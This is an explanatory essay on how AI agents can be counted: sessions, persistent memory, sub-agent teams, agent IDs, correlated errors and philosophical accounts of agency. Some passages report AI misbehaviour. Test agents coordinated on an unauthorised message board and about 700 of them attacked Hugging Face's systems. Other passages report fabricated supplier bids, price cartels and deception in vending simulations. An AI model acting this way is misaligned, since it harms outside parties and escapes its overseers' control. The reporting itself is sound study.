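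Anthropic writes that Mythos Preview "could work for 'at least' 16 hours". The 16 hours are how long people need for the tasks, not how long a session runs. A session might take 40 minutes to complete a task that takes a programmer eight hours, or it could take longer than the programmer if the tests are slow enough.

Anthropic's study of agent use measured running time directly. By early 2026, Claude Code's longest stretches of work without human intervention had grown from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic claims half of its agent tool calls are to do with software engineering*. The length of these stretches depends on what people ask for and how often they interrupt, as well as on what the model can do. They can't be converted into time horizons, which come from a fixed set of tasks.

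### Anthropic's 30,000 agents

In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on its own use of AI in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Neither that article nor Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* nor CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* explains what counts as one agent.

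The phrase "at any one time" rules out a monthly total but leaves unclear what was counted as an agent. In its earlier study, Anthropic defined an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions. That definition would cover a session, a persistent worker, or a sub-agent that a session starts for a small part of its job. If the 30,000 include sub-agents and each main session has five of them, only 5,000 are main sessions.

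Other figures from the announcement allow an estimate of the number of active streams without defining an agent. Anthropic's monitoring software analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August, or about 373 a second. If each decision takes one request and six seconds to generate, an average of about 2,200 streams would be active at once. At 20 seconds per decision, the average would be about 7,500.

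If the same 30,000 agents made all of the billion decisions, each agent made one about every 80 seconds. The invoice session makes one every 26 seconds. Anthropic's agents may have been slower because many were waiting at any given moment, perhaps for an experiment to finish, or because their decisions took longer to generate.

Transcript counts suggest that many of the agents were short-lived. A second monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, according to Mint, and Business Today reports that this is one or two in every thousand. That implies a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. If each transcript belonged to one agent and 30,000 agents were active at a time, the average agent would last only three to six minutes, by Little's law. Each transcript would also contain about two to five decisions.

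That would fit a large number of short sessions and sub-agents much better than 30,000 persistent workers. But the agents could last much longer if the monitoring system splits long sessions into several transcripts or covers more than the one platform. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing how many sessions start each day and how long they stay open.

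## Persistent workers: memory, role and identity across sessions

A month after the invoice fix, a customer in Auckland complains that a credit note has the wrong date too. The developer opens a new session, which starts with an empty transcript. Unless something was saved from the earlier session, the model will again have to search the code and work out that the server uses London time.

A persistent worker is a role that carries on from one session to the next because ordinary software stores four things outside the transcript:

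- Notes and files, such as a note on which function converts server time to the customer's local date.
- A role description: maintain the shop's code, leave the tax rules alone, ask before changing anything on a Friday.
- Accounts and permissions, which let the agent open the code and the bug tracker under its own name.
- Unfinished tasks, which now include the credit note.

Between sessions, the shop's maintenance agent consists of some stored text and a few entries in access lists. Many products have only a memory, like a chatbot that stores its user's food allergies, or only a job, like a script that asks a model for a news summary every morning. Anyone who counts persistent workers has to decide whether to include such products.

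### How notes get from one session to the next

The model saves a note by generating a tool call that contains the text, which the harness writes to a file or database. Some harnesses also prompt the model for a summary when a session ends. When the next session starts, the harness can put notes in the first prompt or give the model a tool for looking them up.

If the agent handles four bug reports a day and writes 300 tokens of notes about each, it accumulates 438,000 tokens in a year, more than twice what fits in a 200,000-token context window. Something therefore has to select which notes the model sees.

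Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending machine, provided three kinds of storage. One was a scratchpad for free text. Another was a key-value store, where the model saves a note under an exact name and needs that name to get it back. The last was a vector database, which finds notes by meaning. A separate small model turns each note into a list of numbers, n, and does the same with the search query, q. The database then returns the notes with the highest

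similarity(q, n) = (q · n) / (‖q‖ ‖n‖)

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and around 0 when they have nothing to do with each other. A search for "credit note shows wrong day" would probably find the note about invoice dates. It could easily miss a note that the accountant exports all credit notes at noon, which the agent needs before it changes their format.

A note can therefore fail to help in several ways. The model may never write it, the search may miss it, the model may not run a search at all, or the note may be out of date. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in Backlund and Petersson's test, wrote a long summary of every day's business to its scratchpad and never retrieved any of them. (Writing the summaries may still have helped it reason, as they point out.)

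People learn on the job differently, because practice changes them. A programmer who has fixed fifty date bugs starts to suspect time zones before she consciously remembers any of them, and she couldn't write down everything that makes her faster. The shop's agent has the same weights after fifty bugs as it had before the first. It resembles a series of locum doctors, each fully trained but new to the hospital, who have only the patient's chart to go on. The shop could train a private version of the model on the agent's past work, but that would create a second model.

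Written memory has advantages over human experience. The shop can read it, correct a wrong note, delete a customer's details or quickly give the whole file to another agent.

### How well agents keep up long-running work

In the original Vending-Bench, the model ran a vending machine but could see only the last 30,000 tokens of its history at each step, so it had to look up anything older. It started with $500, paid $2 a day, and had to order stock by email, set prices and keep the machine full. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of $2,218 over five runs. A person who spent five hours on the same task ended with $844, though one person is too few for a reliable comparison.

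Some runs went much worse than the average. In Sonnet's shortest run, the model treated orders as delivered before they had arrived, couldn't stock the machine, declared the business closed and tried to contact the FBI when the daily fee charges continued. Every model failed in some runs. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these failures and the moment the context window filled up, so a bigger window alone probably wouldn't have prevented them.

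A harder version lasts a full simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the test's maker, Andon Labs, estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports a record average of $11,182 for Claude Opus 5, about 18% of that. The comparison is loose because the human figure is an estimate and TechRepublic describes the Opus 5 run as competitive, which may mean that rival businesses took some of the sales. The model also fabricated supplier bids, so the balance doesn't measure only how well it ran the business.

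*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence. In its 180-day simulation, one agent managed 20 vending machines with a shared warehouse and 40,000 yuan. Deliveries took three days, stock could expire, and each visit to a machine cost 35 yuan. The agent had a notebook that stayed intact whenever the harness compacted its transcript. Five current models each did three runs, and all 15 made money.

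They also tested a simple program that sets stock levels with standard formulas from inventory theory and restocks the machines weekly. It finished with 211,000 yuan. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 309,000 and beat the program in all three runs, while the other four models didn't beat it in any of their 12 runs. The program is designed for this kind of task, so losing to it isn't the same as losing to a human manager, but it does suggest that the four weaker models lost money on routine decisions that a fixed rule would have got right.

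Daily growth in assets fell in 13 of the 15 runs between roughly the second month and the sixth, whereas one might expect profits to rise if the agents had learned their business as a person does. Shi and colleagues warn that stock levels and outside conditions had also changed, so the fall doesn't prove that the agents failed to learn. Still, multiplying an agent's output in an early month by six would probably have overstated its output over half a year.

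Some individual mistakes are easier to interpret. On day 163, GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send four units of a product to each of four machines when the warehouse had only three units in total. The simulator rejected all four instructions, and the model then sent the three units to one machine. On day 168, it issued the same four impossible instructions and corrected them in the same way. In a run with Kimi K3, the agent placed an identical order for 21 products six times. The last order added 80 units of a product when it already had 2,158. The agent could have checked the stock figures through its tools each time. A longer notebook would not have helped unless the model had also changed its ordering routine.

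Agents have also run real vending machines. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven in the offices of AI and related companies. Agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, and people helped with the physical work. In Project Vend, which Andon Labs ran with Anthropic, the agent could find suppliers and deal with customers, but it lost money in the first phase, partly because customers talked it into discounts. The second phase went better, but the team had introduced a newer model, new instructions, more tools and new roles at the same time. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) notes that nobody can therefore tell which change helped.

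### Four changes to the maintenance agent

When the shop replaces the model but keeps the memory, it still has one maintenance agent, with the same accounts, notes and backlog, although two models have filled the role. For planning the week's work, this is one agent throughout.

However, the new model may behave differently. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 earned less than earlier models in the same simulated job. It also took part in fewer price cartels, and Andon Labs found none of the deceptive behaviour it had seen in Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. An auditor assessing the safety of the shop's agent should therefore treat it as untested once the model changes, regardless of its earlier record.

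Replacement can also be gradual. Arbel and colleagues compare an AI agent to the Ship of Theseus, whose crew replaces the planks one by one until no original plank is left. They ask when the old agent stops existing if it gets new weights, then new instructions, then a new context. The shop can count its agents without answering this, because it has one maintenance agent on every date. It needs an answer only for questions that depend on the past, such as whether last year's tests still apply.

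**The shop erases the memory and keeps the model.** If only the notes are erased, the shop still has one agent, which can open the same code and has the same bugs to fix. The agent has lost its notes about the shop but keeps its general programming skill, which is in the weights. A manager would count it as one worker with the experience of a new hire. If the agent had promised a customer a refund, that promise might be lost with the notes.

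If the shop also deletes the role description, accounts and task list, the number of persistent workers falls from one to zero. The model is unaffected and still answers everyone else's requests.

**The shop copies the memory to 100 new workers.** Suppose the shop opens 100 sister shops and gives each an agent with its own accounts, its own bugs and a copy of the notes. There are now 101 persistent workers, although their notes are identical at first. Arbel and colleagues ask which branch counts as the original after an agent is copied. For bookkeeping, the shop can treat the worker that kept the old accounts as the original.

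One agent's year of notes can be made available to 100 others without any training period, which no human firm can do. The group then has one year of experience that all 101 agents can read, not 101 years of experience. If the agents are fixing bugs in 101 shops, the right count is 101, provided there are enough chips to run them. If they are giving independent opinions on one hard bug, the right count is much closer to one, because they all have the same model and the same notes.

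**One hundred simultaneous sessions share one memory.** Now one shop with one agent receives 100 bug reports at once. The harness opens 100 sessions under the same role, accounts and notes. By the definition above, that is one persistent worker and 100 sessions. If each session has the 24% duty cycle estimated for the invoice bug, about 24 streams would be active at a typical moment.

When one session saves a note, the text doesn't appear in the other 99 transcripts until the harness adds it or the model looks it up. Sessions can also damage the memory they share. AutoVend's notebook tool overwrites the old version with each save, which is fine for one session at a time. But if two sessions read the same version, add a line each and save, the second save deletes the first session's line. Two sessions could also both see that a refund is outstanding and both send it. A database can prevent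 both problems by locking a record while one session is using it, as bank software does.

While the rush lasts, these 100 sessions could fix about as many bugs per hour as 100 agents with separate memories. A headcount of persistent workers would count the sessions as one worker and the agents as 100. Sessions are the better unit for measuring available labour, but access to the customer database should be counted by account, because all 100 sessions share one account and closing it would stop them all.

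### Registered agents and running agents

An idle agent takes up only a little disk space. The year of notes mentioned above comes to about two megabytes of text, less than a typical phone photo. But if Llama 3 70B processed all of it at once, the keys and values would fill more than 140 gigabytes of GPU memory, at the rate worked out earlier.

Even a worker in a busy role may be idle most of the time. In AutoVend, GPT-6.1 Sol made an average of 3,950 tool calls in 180 simulated days, or 22 a day. If each call took 20 seconds to generate, the same job in real time would occupy a stream for about seven minutes a day. One replica with 120 streams could then serve more than 23,000 such managers, if their work were spread evenly around the clock. Model use for half a year of management cost about $240 in total for GPT-6.1 Sol and about $3 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, going by the profit per dollar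 of model use that Shi and colleagues report.

So a company can register far more agents than it could run at once. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that became popular in January 2026, even let people register agents without running anything. The site advertised 1.5 million agents. Researchers at Wiz, a security company, found its database open to anyone on the internet. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the database listed only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. In early February the site's figure was more than 1.6 million agents, Fortune (2026) reported.

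The database also shows that the site was counting account records. The example that Wiz published has a name, an identification number, some secret codes, a popularity score and a number of followers, but no model, memory or sign that a program is running. Nothing limited how fast one person could create these records, so a short script could have added a million overnight. Moltbook also didn't check whether an AI was behind an account, and people could post as "agents" themselves.

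This does not show how many of the agents were active. The database contained 4,060 private conversations between agents. Even if each involved two agents that appeared in no other conversation, only about one agent in 185 had used private messaging. That is weak evidence that few agents were active, because most activity on the site was public.

Even if all 1.5 million agents had been real, they would have needed only modest computing power. At one six-second request per agent per day, an average of 104 streams would have been active, which a single replica could handle. At 100 requests per agent per day, they would have needed about 87 replicas. Moltbook's figure counts accounts in a database, which is a clear unit, but it doesn't show how many agents were running. Anthropic's figure of 30,000 is for agents at work at any one time, but it comes without a definition of an agent.

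### What an agent's identifier is attached to

An identifier could make agents easier to count if it belonged to the thing one wanted to count. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known proposal. It compares an AI's ID to an aircraft's tail number, which leads to the maintenance and accident records of one particular Boeing 747. The ID would combine a unique string with information such as who operates the system, how it performed in tests and whether it has been involved in incidents.

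The tail number in this scheme belongs to an "instance", defined as a context window together with its initial user, which is roughly one chat session. Asking the chatbot to regenerate an answer starts a new instance. At four sessions a day, the shop's agent would use at least 1,460 IDs a year. That would suit an investigator who wants to know which session sent a certain email, but not someone counting maintenance agents.

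Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this definition omits memory, and they offer a more general one in an appendix. Their IDs can also list an instance's external memory and link the instance to any others that it created or that created it. These links would suit an agent that starts its own helpers. The shop's successive sessions don't create one another, so the shared notes would connect them better.

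Arbel and colleagues propose attaching the identifier to a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which people would own and AIs would run. Each legally valid action by the company, such as signing a contract, would need a digital certificate, and an AI manager could pass limited permissions to other AIs. The certificate would stay the same even if every model and session behind it changed. It is meant to establish who is legally responsible for an action, so it doesn't have to show how many AIs took part.

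| Identifier | What it belongs to | If the shop's agent opens 100 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| ID proposed by Chan and colleagues | One context window and its initial user | At least 100 IDs |
| Ordinary API token | A user or a device | One token, if the sessions share it |
| Moltbook token | A registered account | One token |
| A-corp certificate | A legal entity with human owners | One certificate, which other agents may also use |

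An identifier is also only as reliable as the method used to verify it. Chan and colleagues describe three kinds of fraud: altering an ID on its way to the recipient, inventing one and attributing it to a trusted issuer, and attaching a genuine ID to a different AI. Moltbook was vulnerable to the third. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* describes the site's tokens as, in effect, an agent's proof of identity, and the open database exposed about 1.5 million of them. Anyone who copied a token could post as the agent it belonged to, using any model or none, without changing the number of registered agents.

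## Teams of agents: one worker or many

Suppose the wrong date also appears on the shop's credit notes, delivery slips and monthly statements, and the developer wants everything fixed by the evening. One session could fix the documents one by one, or a team of sessions could fix them at the same time. Even with a team, the developer may see what looks like a single, unusually fast AI.

### What the members of a team share

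A lead session can split the job among sub-agents. The shop's lead might start one for the credit notes, one for the slips and one for the statements. Each sub-agent gets instructions from the lead, works with its own transcript and sends back a report. The lead's transcript includes these reports but not the dozens of requests behind each one.

*AttriSwarm* (2026), a system that searches large document collections for evidence, strictly separates its sub-agents. The lead agent splits a question into narrower searches, which sub-agents run in parallel. Ordinary software then removes duplicate pages and gives each remaining page to a separate sub-agent, which sees only that page and the matching part of the question. Fifty pages therefore need fifty sub-agents at this stage, but the user gets one answer and would reasonably say that one system produced it.

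Sub-agents can run on different models from the lead. *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of how well models lead such teams, describes each sub-agent by its role, its model, its tools and the text it starts with. The lead chooses all of these during the job, so nobody can know in advance how many sub-agents there will be. The total can also exceed the number running at once. A lead that starts 100 sub-agents in five waves of 20 never has more than 21 sessions open, including its own.

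A team can also work without a lead. Its members work as equals on shared files, and each sees the others' finished work but not their transcripts. In a third arrangement, several sessions attempt the same task independently, and the developer keeps one result. These sessions resemble a single worker with a better chance of success, as do the parallel attempts inside one request.

| Arrangement | Model | Transcript | Memory | Goal | Natural count |
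|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead and sub-agents | Same or mixed | Separate, with reports to the lead | The lead keeps the reports | The lead sets each part | One for the customer, many for whoever supplies the chips |
| Equals in one workspace | Same or mixed | Separate | Shared files | Common goal, separate tasks | Many |
| Independent attempts, one kept | Usually the same | Separate after the same prompt | Nothing shared during the work | Identical | One |

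### Kimi K2.5 and its hundred sub-agents

Kimi K2.5, an open-source model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026, is a well-known example of a model that leads a team. According to Kimi's announcement, it can direct up to 100 sub-agents, which make up to 1,500 tool calls, and finish up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. In *Kimi K2.5*, the programmer Simon Willison takes this "agent swarm" to mean better tool use over long sequences, plus training in how to divide a task among several agents.

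If one run reached both limits, each sub-agent would make an average of 15 tool calls. The invoice session made 40 requests, so 100 of these sub-agents would take about as many steps as 38 such sessions.

The increase in speed is also much smaller than the number of sub-agents. A standard formula for parallel work, Amdahl's law, gives

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

where n is the number of workers and p is the share of the work that they can divide. A speed-up of 4.5 with 100 sub-agents implies that p is about 79%. The remaining 21% would be work such as planning and combining the results, and it would limit the speed-up to about 4.7 even with a million sub-agents. This is only a rough guide, because Kimi gives both numbers as upper limits and they may come from different runs.

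The technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) gives the same maximum speed-up, 4.5 times, for wide searches, which collect many separate items. Using the team also raised the score from 72.8% to 79.0% on a measure that combines the share of correct items it found with the share of its results that were correct. For a customer who needs one list of items, Kimi K2.5 with its sub-agents resembles one faster and somewhat more accurate worker more than it resembles 100 workers.

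### Sixteen Claude agents build a compiler

A project at Anthropic in early 2026 shows how much the count can vary for a team without a lead. Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, describes how he set 16 agents to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a processor can run. It had to be able to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and each worked in a loop:

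1. The harness starts a new Claude Code session in a fresh container, with a copy of the shared code.
2. The session reads the project's notes, chooses a task and claims it by adding a small file to a shared folder. If two sessions claim the same task, the version-control software makes the second one choose another.
3. The session does the work, merges in the other agents' changes, uploads its own and removes the claim.
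4. The harness starts the next session.

Over two weeks, the agents wrote 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. The finished compiler could build a working Linux kernel for three types of processor, although for one of them it relied on GCC, an established compiler, for an early part of the startup code. The code it produced ran more slowly than code compiled by GCC with all optimisations turned off. Willison reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that the compiler expert Chris Lattner compared it to something a strong undergraduate team might build.

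| Unit | Count | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 1 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Team | 1 | One shared code base and one product |
| Agents | 16 | Loops running side by side |
| Sessions | Nearly 2,000 | Carlini's count |
| Requests | About 47,000 to 470,000 | Estimate, assuming 3,000 to 300 output tokens per request |
| Output tokens | 140 million | Carlini's count |
| Active streams, on average | About 2.3 | Estimate, assuming 50 tokens a second for two weeks |

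The agents also processed two billion input tokens. On average, each loop ran about 125 sessions, and each session cost about $10 and produced 70,000 tokens. If all 16 loops ran for the full two weeks, a session lasted about 2.7 hours, and the estimate of 2.3 active streams implies a duty cycle of about 14%, compared with 24% for the invoice session. The lower figure seems plausible for a project with so much testing. Carlini writes that Claude will spend hours running tests if left alone, and he added a faster option that ran only a sample of them.

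Most of the 16 agents don't fit the definition of a persistent worker very well. Each new session's only information about the previous one in its loop came from shared files, which sessions in the other 15 loops could also read. A loop was therefore more like 125 workers in succession than one persistent worker. The best candidates for persistent workers were agents with standing roles, such as maintaining the documentation or removing duplicate code. One agent accidentally ended its own loop by shutting down the program that was running it, which left one fewer agent but the same model and the same notes.

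Sixteen agents were hardly better than one at getting the compiler to compile the Linux kernel, because it was a single large task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes. Earlier, the compiler had failed hundreds of separate tests, so each agent could pick a different failure.

Carlini solved this by changing the test to compile most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the kernel failed to run, the fault was probably in that selection, and further tests could narrow it down. The agents could then work on different bugs in different files. The project had 16 agents throughout, but they did the work of more than one only after this change.

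### How METR counted the agents in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents for the evaluation, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 of them used a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 of these took part in the attack.

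METR counted each run as one agent. Each run had a security exercise to complete, a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and a transcript of its actions and reasoning, so it was a session in the sense used here. Some runs lasted for days and produced transcripts of many millions of tokens. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. Counting models instead of runs would give two, or perhaps slightly more, because METR couldn't rule out a few others.

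The figure of 1,200 probably comes from a text search. OpenAI looked for transcripts that mentioned the board's location and found 1,196 from the relevant week. METR then randomly sampled 100 messages from the board and tried to find the transcript in which each was written. It concluded that the agents in its collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity.

Counting names would have been less reliable, because the agents chose their own. Two agents with the same exercise chose names beginning with "PHASEONE", which METR at first took to mean a phase of a project.

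The figure of 700 required more judgement, because METR had to decide what counted as taking part, and some agents may have joined only briefly. METR also left much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

OpenAI meant these runs to be isolated from each other, so they began as independent attempts and became a team only when they found the board. The agents were not entirely equals. One sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to it. Arbel and colleagues ask whether acting in concert could make several systems one agent. For METR's purposes, the runs remained separate agents because each still had its own transcript.

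METR also looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and found that over 90% joined in. Their decisions shouldn't count as hundreds of independent judgements that attacking was a good idea, because the agents had read each other's messages and nearly all ran on one of two models.

### When a thousand judgements are worth ten

Suppose the developer asks 1,000 sessions of one model how many days it will take to move the shop's database, and averages the answers. Averaging reduces random errors that differ between sessions, but not errors that all the answers share, such as underestimating how long it takes to move old customer records.

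Let the errors of n answers all have variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two. The variance of their sum is nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The average of m independent answers has variance σ²/m. The two variances are equal when

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

so m is the number of independent answers that would be equally precise.

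| Number of answers | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 10 | 2.0 |

As n grows, m approaches 1/ρ, so even a small correlation puts a low limit on m. If a single estimate is typically wrong by four days, the average of 1,000 independent estimates would typically be wrong by about three hours. If the estimates had a correlation of 0.1, their average would typically be wrong by 1.3 days, and at 0.5 by 2.8 days.

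A similar problem affects checking. Suppose one session makes a mistake in 10% of its fixes, and a second session reviews every fix. If the reviewer misses one mistake in ten, 1% of the fixes still contain a mistake after review. If it misses half of them because it shares the first session's misunderstanding of time zones, 5% do. Another reviewer with the same model and instructions might catch very few of the remaining mistakes.

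The formula doesn't apply when agents divide the work. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) distinguishes between adding agents as parallel attempts and adding them in different roles. If 1,000 sessions each work on a different bug and each has a 90% chance of fixing it, they will fix 900 on average whatever the correlation, which is far more than two sessions could. A high correlation makes the total less predictable, because a misunderstanding shared by all the sessions could spoil hundreds of fixes at once.

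When agents make separate attempts at the same bug, only one has to succeed, provided that a test can identify the successful fix. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. But a 20% average can also mean that the model always fixes one bug in five and never fixes the others, in which case ten attempts are no better than one. The test also has to be good. Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of his agents' environment, and warned that Claude would solve the wrong problem if the test was poor.

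### How much the errors of different models overlap

Developers sometimes use several models in the hope that they will make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do, comparing 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, and 349 models on 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard. For each pair of models, they calculated how often the two gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

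On Helm, the average agreement was 60%, compared with 33% if models picked among the wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13%. Models agreed more often if they came from the same company, had the same underlying design or were more accurate, so better models are not necessarily more independent checkers. Some of the agreement may come from the questions, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the rest.

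These percentages measure agreement between wrong answers, while ρ in the formula is the correlation between numerical errors, so they can't be used for it. A third test in the same paper comes closer to measuring ρ. Twenty models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, and Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the ratings with human ones. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65. At that value, 20 models are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. The true correlation may be lower, because one human rating served as the correct answer for every model, and any error in it made all the models appear wrong in the same direction.

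The researchers also used the résumés to simulate firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm instead used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none, the same share as with five or six firms choosing at random. Some of the shared rejections were correct, since some applicants were a poor match for the job.

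All these tests compare different models, and sessions of one model probably share more errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Wu and colleagues that the code a model writes varies less than the code it learned from, and that changing the prompt or the randomness setting didn't fix this.

The researchers also had one model mark another's answers. The marker tended to overestimate models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. So a review by another company's model is probably better for the shop than one by the same model, but it is still less independent than it looks.

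### Does adding agents help?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. In the first, agents worked separately and software joined their outputs. The second had a lead, the third consisted of equals who debated, and the fourth combined a lead with some direct contact between members. The researchers tested 260 combinations, using six sets of tasks and nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They tried to give each team the same total computing budget as the single agent, so each member could take fewer steps.

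| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Searching the web | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

Across all tasks and kinds of team, the average change relative to a single agent was −0.3%, but results ranged from a gain of 81% in financial analysis to a loss of 70% in Minecraft.

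Records of individual runs help explain the range. In financial analysis, one agent could look at news and regulation, another at company filings and a third at the effect on operations, and the lead agent could combine their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item. A team split the recipe, inventory and crafting among three agents, although only the crafting needed its own agent, and messages between the three used up part of the budget.

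Teams with a lead took an average of 27.7 turns per task, compared with 7.2 for a single agent. Kim, Gu and colleagues also fitted a curve to the number of turns, T, for a team of n agents:

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)¹·⁷²⁴

The curve gives about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten, but these figures are extrapolations because the main experiments used no more than four agents. In a smaller test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. Teams of Gemini 2.5 Pro with a lead agent gained less from each extra agent once they had more than five.

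They also suggest a rule of thumb that a team is unlikely to help when a single agent already succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The results for bug fixing and Minecraft fit this rule, though office tasks are a partial exception. The statistical support is weaker than it first appears. The tendency for extra agents to help less as the single agent improves was no longer statistically significant once the analysis allowed for there being only six sets of tasks. Two of the six sets also had only 20 tasks each, so a typical result from them has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

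Mixing different models in one team didn't reliably improve its results either. In a small test on web searches, mixed teams with a lead scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model, while mixed teams of equals scored 2 points higher. A weaker model can lower the quality of the team's work even if it makes different mistakes from the stronger one.

These experiments test agents that divide a fixed budget, not teams in which each new agent adds its own computing power. Carlini's agents could keep working for two weeks, and a single agent with a sixteenth of their budget would probably have built much less of a compiler. The team whose agents had no contact also differs from independent attempts checked by a good test, because the software combined all the outputs instead of picking the best one.

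*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a study of agents that build applications, let total token use grow with team size. Tokens per agent were lowest at about eight agents and rose in larger teams. At those rates, 16 agents building one application use more tokens than two teams of eight building one each. This comparison covers only token use, so the larger team might still finish sooner or build a better application.

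## Which unit is one agent: arguments from mind, goals and responsibility

METR counted transcripts in the Hugging Face incident to find out what each run had done. A philosopher asking which AI has beliefs or interests, or a judge deciding which AI to penalise, may need a different unit. The choice also matters for Karnofsky's argument, because several hundred million AIs are more dangerous if they all share a goal than if each one's only goal is to finish its own task.

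### Five requirements for whatever answers the user

Suppose the shop's developer opens a session by writing that the tax code is off limits. Thirty requests later, the AI proposes a fix and adds that it has left the tax code alone. Most people would say that the AI believed the tax code was off limits. Chalmers calls this a quasi-belief, so that he can discuss it without first settling whether software has real beliefs, and he asks what it is that has the quasi-belief. Beckmann and Butlin list the five requirements he sets:

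- Interactivity: it really does process the user's messages and produce the replies.
- Persistence: it lasts through the conversation.
- Coherence: its apparent beliefs and desires fit together.
- Faithfulness: the beliefs and desires that a theory assigns to it are the ones it appears to have.
- Unity: it is a single system.

In ordinary commercial deployments, a conversation can move between machines, a machine can serve many conversations, and the model can change partway through a conversation. The candidates imply different numbers of interlocutors in these cases, as the table shows.

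| Candidate | One conversation runs on ten machines | One machine serves 120 conversations | The model changes halfway through a conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Physical instance | 10 | 1 | Usually 2 |
| Virtual instance | 1 | 120 | 2 |
| Thread | 1 | 120 | 1 |
| Persona within a conversation | 1, if the character stays the same | At least 120 | At least 2 |

Chalmers rejects the model as the agent for three reasons. As an abstract function it would exist even if nobody ran it, it doesn't change during a conversation, and its behaviour differs too much between conversations to fit one set of beliefs. The first objection doesn't apply if "the model" means the model as companies run it, but the third still does. In the shop's conversation, for example, the tax code is off limits, while another customer may have asked the same model to rewrite theirs.

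A physical instance does the processing, but it fails on persistence when the scheduler moves the session to another replica, and on coherence when the replica is also serving 119 other people. In an earlier paper, *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors of a GPU cluster?*, Shiller distinguishes two ways to look for a mind if what matters is how its states work together. One can choose a piece of hardware and ask whether it has the right organisation, or find the organisation first and accept whatever hardware carries it out. The first method finds nothing suitable in a data centre, because no piece of hardware corresponds to a single conversation, while the second leads to the virtual instance.

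People regularly deal with things similar to a virtual instance, even though it may sound less real than a machine. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?*, a forum post, repeats Chalmers's example of an Amazon shopping cart. The cart runs on machines around the world, yet a shopper who adds a kettle and later a toaster has one cart with two items in it.

Chalmers settles on the thread because it persists when the model changes (last column of the table). If a service switches from a fast model to a reasoning model during a conversation, the user has talked to two interlocutors if we count virtual instances, but only one if we count threads. The thread is less unified, though, because the two models may differ in what they know and how they behave.

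### Whether anything lasts from one step to the next

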